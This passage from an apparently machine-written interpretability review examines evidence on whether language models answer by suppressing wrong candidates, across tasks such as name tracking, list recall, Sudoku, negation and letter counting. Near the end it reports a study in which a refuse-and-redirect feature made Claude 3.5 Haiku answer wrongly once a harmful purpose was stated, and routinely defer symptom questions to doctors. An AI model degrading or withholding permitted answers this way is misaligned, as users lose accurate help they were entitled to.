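*Every Component Is a Lookup* also uses a single run, but passes credit back to the input tokens. Its method, UNPACK (released as the software library unpacklm), starts with each component's direct contribution to the output. It then divides that credit among the earlier components that shaped an attention head's queries, keys and values. The credit keeps its sign, so a token can receive a negative share.

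The study compared naming prompts with controls in which all three names were different, to separate suppression from ordinary copying. The table shows the credit at each position as a percentage of all positive credit. The two control columns are for the third name, which is in the same position as the second John.

| Model | Control: third name, credit for predicting itself | Control: third name, credit for predicting another name | First John, credit for predicting John | Second John, credit for predicting John |
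|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 23.9 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 7.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.9 | 14.1 | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 19.9 | 1.9 | 48.8 | −18.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15.5 | 4.4 | 41.3 | −39.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5 | 5.1 | 35.1 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14.7 | 4.1 | 33.9 | −29.3 |

In the controls, a name gets substantial credit for predicting itself. In the naming task, the first John keeps this credit, but the second John's credit falls to nearly zero or below. This fits the known circuit in GPT-2 small and suggests that the Pythia models use something similar.

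The study treats Pythia-2.8B as a partial exception because its second John keeps some positive credit. But the gap between the two mentions is larger in Pythia-2.8B (31.7 points) than in Pythia-160M (24.7), so that credit is weak evidence that the larger model's circuit is less structured.

In GPT-2 small, the gap between the two mentions was 14.9 points when UNPACK traced attention through queries, keys and values, but 7.3 when it used only keys. This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. When the researchers traced those queries separately, an S-inhibition head was always among the 100 strongest sources and was typically the strongest.

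These figures show how the method divides credit in one run, but not what would happen if the second John were changed. The study tested token credit only on the naming task, where researchers already knew what pattern to expect, so a low score at a repeated word in another task would be weaker evidence of suppression.

### What an edge leaves out

Even a correct attribution graph is only a partial account of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes this point about its own graphs, whose nodes are parts of a model's weights. A full account would let someone calculate the model's output, but an attribution graph records only how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt, not the function that relates them.

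Different inhibitory mechanisms can therefore produce the same edge. Suppose an inhibitor has an activation of 2 and its edge to a later feature is −2. The later feature might lose 1 for each unit of the inhibitor's activation, or lose 2 whenever the inhibitor is active at all. Halving the inhibitor's activation would reduce the loss to 1 in the first case and leave it at 2 in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements at several strengths, as in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments.

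Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with interventions on the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When they altered activations, the model underlying the graphs predicted the direction of the changes fairly well one layer later (average cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over further layers. A single inhibitory edge between nearby layers is therefore better supported than a long chain of inhibition, which needs to be tested with an intervention at each step.

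## 2023 to 2026: How often models answer by elimination

Since 2023, researchers have looked for elimination in tasks where ruling things out seems natural, such as listing answers without repeating any, solving Sudoku and answering questions that contain "not". Others have found components that lower the right answer's score. A convincing case for elimination would show that wrong candidates become active, that some component lowers their scores, and that removing this component changes the model's answer. Few studies test all three, and several depend on direct readouts, which can make erasure look like suppression.

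### Ruling out answers without lowering them

A toy model shows that ruling answers out doesn't require suppression. The model had one attention layer with two heads and no MLP, and it learned from sequences of numbers. In the relevant sequences, the last number was 0 and two earlier positions held numbers from 1 to 4. The order of those two numbers didn't matter, and each of the ten possible pairs had its own correct answer.

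Each head learned to rank the four numbers and attend only to the highest-ranked one present. Head A ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1, and head B ranked them 1, 4, 3, 2. When head A attends to 3, the other number can't be 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. Head A therefore raises only the answers for 3 paired with 3, 4 or 1. The table shows what happens when the sequence contains 3 and 4, assuming each head adds 1 to every answer it supports.

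| Answer for the pair | Head A, attending to 3 | Head B, attending to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two heads narrow ten answers to one without lowering any logit. Each wrong answer loses because at most one head supports it. Direct logit attribution would correctly show two promoters and no suppressors. In another two-head toy model, trained on a different task, one head cancels the other's support for a wrong answer, so even tiny models can learn either method.

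### Listing several answers

A model that lists answers has to recall several without repeating any. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only the lists in which all three answers were right, which were about 70 percent of the lists for countries but 10 to 15 percent for artists and actors.

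Projecting the output of each attention and MLP layer onto the logits just before each answer showed that attention in the middle layers mainly copied the subject, such as the name of the country. The MLP layers then raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model hadn't yet given. From layer 28 of 32 onward, both attention and MLP layers lowered the logits of answers the model had already given.

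Suppose the logits for Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou are 18, 17 and 16. The model writes Beijing first. If late layers then lower Beijing's logit by 4, the model writes Shanghai next. If they then lower both Beijing's and Shanghai's logits by 4 from their original values, it writes Guangzhou. Suppression rules out the answers already used, but promotion still determines which remaining answer comes next.

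Attention contributed negatively to the first answer only after the model had given it, which a constant bias against that word couldn't explain. But these contributions are direct readouts, so they could also come from late layers erasing a copy of the earlier answer that was no longer needed.

Yan and Jia also blocked attention from the final position to the earlier answers and compared the MLP outputs with and without the block. With attention intact, late MLP layers lowered the scores of the earlier answers more, which suggests that these layers amplify a signal from attention. They also raised the scores of answers still to come. An earlier answer therefore triggers its own suppression and also helps the model recall new answers.

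Their main causal test doesn't separate the two roles of the earlier answers. They added noise to those answers, restored individual activations and measured how far the probability of the next answer recovered. The largest recoveries were around 0.55, so the earlier answers clearly matter. A more specific test would block attention to them only from layer 28 onwards and count how often the model repeats itself.

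The evidence that the model recalls "all" answers also covers only the three it listed, rather than every city or song it could have named. Still, the model raises the later answers before it lists them, which is good evidence that several candidates are active at once. Many claims of elimination lack such evidence.

### Sudoku

Sudoku offers a cleaner test because its rules determine exactly which candidates to exclude. A player fills a grid of 81 cells so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. Each of its 729 move tokens stands for one digit in one cell, so the logits show which digits the model scores highest in each cell.

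Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes. A head specialised in one column lowers a digit's logit in all the column's cells if the digit is already there, and raises it if the digit is missing. The researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the final logits of moves that would illegally repeat a digit.

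| Head | Region | Change for illegal moves in the region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

These gaps make an illegal move 2.6 to 5.4 times as likely relative to any move whose logit stays the same. The comparison regions show that the effect is specific to where each head attends. The experiment measured final logits, so later erasure can't produce the result, and self-repair would probably make the gaps look too small.

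But replacing a head's output with its average doesn't distinguish lowering an illegal digit's score from failing to raise it. Suppose each digit is missing from a column in half the puzzles, and a head adds 2 to the scores of missing digits and nothing to those already there. Its average contribution would be 1, so the replacement would raise the scores of illegal digits by 1 even though the head had never lowered them. Kniazev and Fijalkow's direct readout did show negative contributions for digits already placed. Together, the two results are good evidence of suppression, although the same heads also promote missing digits.

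Another experiment tested whether this information affects the model's choice. Along the directions in the residual stream that record which digits each row, column and box contains, the researchers substituted values from the board one move later. The digit the model was about to place therefore appeared to be there already. At layer 4, the logit of that move fell by about 25, and the model's top prediction changed in more than 99 percent of cases. The new top move was legal on the original board 73 percent of the time.

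The last MLP layer then selects a cell to fill. When a cell has only one possible digit, that digit already ranks first before this layer 98.77 percent of the time. In the layer, 91 neurons, one or two for each cell, detect such cells and raise the logits of all nine digits there by nearly equal amounts. Replacing the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, but barely changed another cell with only one possible digit.

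In the list task, promotion comes before suppression, but here the model first separates legal from illegal digits and then raises the whole set. Because contributions to a logit add up, either order can give the right candidate the highest logit.

This is the strongest evidence for elimination in any of these tasks, but it comes from one small model trained only on Sudoku. Sudoku also favours elimination more than most questions do, because its rules define a legal digit by what is already on the board.

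### Negation

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by elimination, activating representations of several animals and suppressing the amphibians. It could also build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes words such as "mammal". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of both methods in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but more of the second.

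They first tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". The models preferred the right answer on 92 to 97 percent of the ordinary prompts, but on only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the logit difference in the right direction at least 95 percent of the time. The models therefore responded to the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer.

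Part of the problem was that later attention layers promoted the answer to the prompt without the negation. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards to the first and current tokens, so the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. This estimate is optimistic because they chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy.

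To see how language models process negation, researchers projected attention outputs from layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary. Another language model then labelled the ten tokens each layer promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. In more than 80 percent of examples, at least one promoted token related to the meaning of the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30 percent, at least one suppressed token related to the concept being negated, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe.

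These percentages count how many examples qualified and don't measure the size of the effect. Each example had up to ninety chances to qualify, with ten tokens in each of nine layers. More words may also fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which would make construction easier to find than suppression. Running the same count on the ordinary prompts would show how much of the 80 percent depends on the negation.

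The projections also don't detect suppression that works by redirecting attention, and the researchers kept attention patterns in the other layers fixed during their patching experiments. The experiments do show that attention around layer 14 matters for answering negated prompts correctly, but they don't show how much each mechanism contributes.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found a change in attention. When the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 percent of cases. They did so more often when they had been more confident in the answer.

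The researchers then examined cases where open models gave a suitable alternative, mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. They found three changes after the negation reached the final position:

- Some heads attended less to "Spain" and so retrieved less support for "Madrid".
- Other heads attended more to words such as "the capital of", which supported cities in general.
- Certain MLP neurons promoted a favoured city, such as "Paris".

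Yoon and colleagues call the first change suppression, but the heads stop promoting Madrid and need not lower its logit. Restoring the information the heads had read from "Spain" increased the preference for Madrid, which supports this account.

They ranked neurons with attribution patching, which can give wrong estimates, then checked the ranking by restoring the neurons' ordinary activations on new prompts. This changed the preferred answer more than restoring random neurons did. The promoted alternatives tended to be the same within a category, whatever the original answer was. So when the model chose a city, the reason was not reliably that it differed from the one it had to avoid.

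This helps explain the failures, because if the model's favoured city is the forbidden one, the neurons promote the answer the model should reject. The models did repeat themselves more often in such cases. One head's attention to the tokens that identify the answer fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent in failures.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to repair failed answers. Removing everything the selected heads had read from the answer tokens altered 5 percent of the failed answers. Doubling the change in the selected neurons altered 41 percent, and doing both altered 42 percent. The two interventions aren't equally strong, so the figures don't measure how much of negation each process accounts for. But they suggest that withdrawing support for the original answer is rarely enough to change it without a strong alternative.

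The two studies agree that promotion matters but disagree about what the model promotes. Zhou and colleagues describe a meaning built from the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues describe a general preference within a category. Their questions differ, so both accounts may be correct. Neither supports the view that models usually handle negation by recalling the excluded answer and then ruling it out.

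### Forbidding the right word

Suppression is easier to detect when an instruction requires it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to complete factual statements truthfully without using one forbidden word. For a statement about which state contains the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden word might be the right answer, "California", or a wrong one such as "Florida". On average, the model's odds of giving the right answer were more than a thousand times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

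The researchers divided the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the original embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They replaced each component's output with its value from the prompt that forbade the right answer, leaving all other outputs unchanged. This measures direct effects, so self-repair can't hide them, but it doesn't measure how earlier components affect where a later head attends.

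Replacing the top 35 components together reproduced the full suppression. Two larger versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34. This count has the same weakness as Oskin's count against the net effect, because the remaining components largely cancel out. The effect dropped sharply when the researchers also replaced the lowest-ranked components, which counteract the suppression.

The ten strongest heads gave the forbidden word an average of 19.6 percent of their attention, compared with 0.9 percent for the other heads. They also tended to lower whichever token they attended to. Within the set, the strongest head gave the forbidden word 57 percent of its attention, while another gave it only 0.04 percent.

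Many of these heads attended more to the forbidden word when the model was already predicting it as the answer, much as copy suppression depends on an earlier prediction. This made them easy to trigger by mistake. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 percent. Adding "from California" to the description of the assistant lowered this to 17.7 percent, although the instruction still allowed "California".

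Replacing the strongest suppressor's output with its output from the original prompt made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 percent. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that one head changed the model's answer. It also shows that suppression follows a rough rule rather than the instruction itself.

### Character counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that late layers suppress correct letter counts. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter appeared in a word. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, usually answered 1.

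Simple classifiers trained to read the count from the models' internal states at the end of the word were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. Accuracy was lower at the position where the model gives its answer. The internal states therefore contained the right count, but this doesn't show that the model had ever favoured it.

Datta and colleagues looked for suppression in about 100 wrong predictions. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer and subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the answer the model eventually gave. In Qwen2.5-3B, this difference grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP layer, 9 in the final attention layer and 8 in the final MLP layer. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final MLP layer added about 7.5 points and the other two had little effect.

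The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers can grow even while the correct answer becomes more likely. Suppose an early projection gives the wrong answer "1" a probability of 0.02 and the correct answer "2" a probability of 0.01, and the final probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30, although the correct answer has become thirty times as likely. Selecting only wrong predictions also ensures that the final gap is positive.

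The Qwen results may contain an example of this. Datta and colleagues report that the last layer raised the model's usual answer by about 30 percent, while the gap between that answer and the correct one grew by 17 points. If both figures are in percentage points and cover the same predictions, the correct answer gained about 13 points in that layer.

Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression, but only for one head. When the researchers copied the value of a final-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt the model answered correctly into another prompt, the preference for the right count fell by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts. The broader result fits late layers promoting a habitual answer at least as well as it fits them suppressing the right one. Removing those layers' contributions and measuring accuracy would help distinguish the two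 explanations.

### Heads that work against the right answer

In long problems, a model can make one wrong step after many correct ones. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied these errors in four models on seven tasks, including multiplication and tracking long series of actions. A few kinds of error caused most of the failures. In one task with 50 actions, recalling the wrong name accounted for 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors.

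At the positions of such errors, the researchers zeroed one attention head at a time. Removing any one of four heads raised the right token's average probability by about 0.6. They say these heads suppress correct reasoning, but three of the four are in the first layer, where no answer has yet formed, so those three can't be lowering an active candidate. They must be changing the information that later layers use. Zeroing a head may also remove a constant that those layers rely on.

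The examples were also selected from cases where the model chose a wrong token, often while still giving the right one substantial support. In such cases, anything that weakens the wrong token can make the right one more likely, so removing a head can have this effect even if the head never suppressed the right token. The result is good evidence that the heads favour wrong steps, but weaker evidence that they suppress right ones.

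The practical effect extended beyond the examples used to find the heads. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which heads to remove whenever the main model was uncertain. The table gives average accuracy on the seven tasks, including for a version in which the researchers supplied the exact error positions.

| Model | Original | Heads removed automatically | Heads removed at known errors |
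|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

In the tasks with a comparison, removing randomly chosen heads worked less well than removing selected ones, so the gains don't come only from disturbing an uncertain model. However, the automatic version removed three heads separately and took a majority vote, which differs from permanently removing a harmful component.

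*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) gives clearer evidence of heads that oppose the right answer. Wang gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers, and the task was to infer the rule and label a fifth pair. For each of two families of rules, Wang classified heads by their direct effects on one set of prompts. This classification produced 54 assignments of heads as "writers", which supported the right label, and 27 as "cancellers", which opposed it. Wang then removed the heads as groups on 500 new prompts.

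Setting the cancellers to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. When Wang replaced their outputs with their averages, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29 nats. Removing both left the lead almost unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would have missed their separate effects.

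The models were often only slightly better than chance on these two-label tasks. Removing the cancellers raised Pythia-410M's accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 percent on the same family of rules. The measure combines lowering the right label with raising the wrong one, so a canceller may be doing the second rather than the first. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the task changed to naming antonyms.

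### Interference before the answer forms

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, stating a harmful purpose made Claude 3.5 Haiku choose wrong options. The study is a useful contrast because it tested directly whether a late layer reversed the answer. If one had, the heads that select an option should still have attended to the right one, but they often didn't. Weakening the "refuse-and-redirect" feature restored most of the lost accuracy, so a late reversal could explain little of the loss.

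Before assistant training, the base model answered every question correctly under the same conditions. The training may have created the interference or caused an existing mechanism to affect these questions.

The "refuse-and-redirect" feature also interacts negatively with a feature for medical symptoms. When users describe symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, the model often tells them to see a doctor instead. Similar interference may therefore affect other cases where a model withholds an answer.

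Other models also choose options through attention. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that attend mainly to an option's content, whereas an earlier study of Chinchilla found heads that match a query to the option's letter. In both cases, a model can select an answer by retrieving it, without raising every option's logit and then lowering the wrong ones.

### Common, necessary or usual

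These studies support the claim that suppression is common, in the sense that they found components opposing some candidate in many models and tasks. The Sudoku ablations and Wang's tests on new prompts are especially good evidence because they measure effects on the final output. But researchers chose most of the tasks for their obvious competitors, so we can't infer from the number of positive results how often suppression occurs in ordinary text. Suppression can also hurt, since removing the cancellers improved accuracy.

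The evidence that suppression is necessary on some tasks is narrower. GPT-2 small nearly loses its preference between two names without the heads that redirect attention away from the repeated one. The Sudoku model's choice depends on its record of digits already placed, though its heads both lower the scores of those digits and raise the scores of missing ones. Suppression is plausibly necessary for listing answers too, but confirming this requires a test that removes only the late suppression.

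Even these results show only how particular models solve a task, which may be solvable without suppression. In Dahiya and Blondin's mature Pythia models, the right name usually still scored higher than the repeated one without the main suppressing head. Other components can evidently favor the right name enough on their own, and the toy model shows that a model can also rule out an answer by withholding support from it.

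None of the studies shows that models usually reach answers by elimination. Even when a prompt contains negation, which seems to suit elimination, models rely heavily on promoting an alternative. Oskin's limited test on ordinary text found little sign of opposition aimed at particular losing tokens. To show that elimination is usual, a study would need a broad sample of ordinary predictions in which wrong candidates first become active and removing the opposition to them usually changes the answer.
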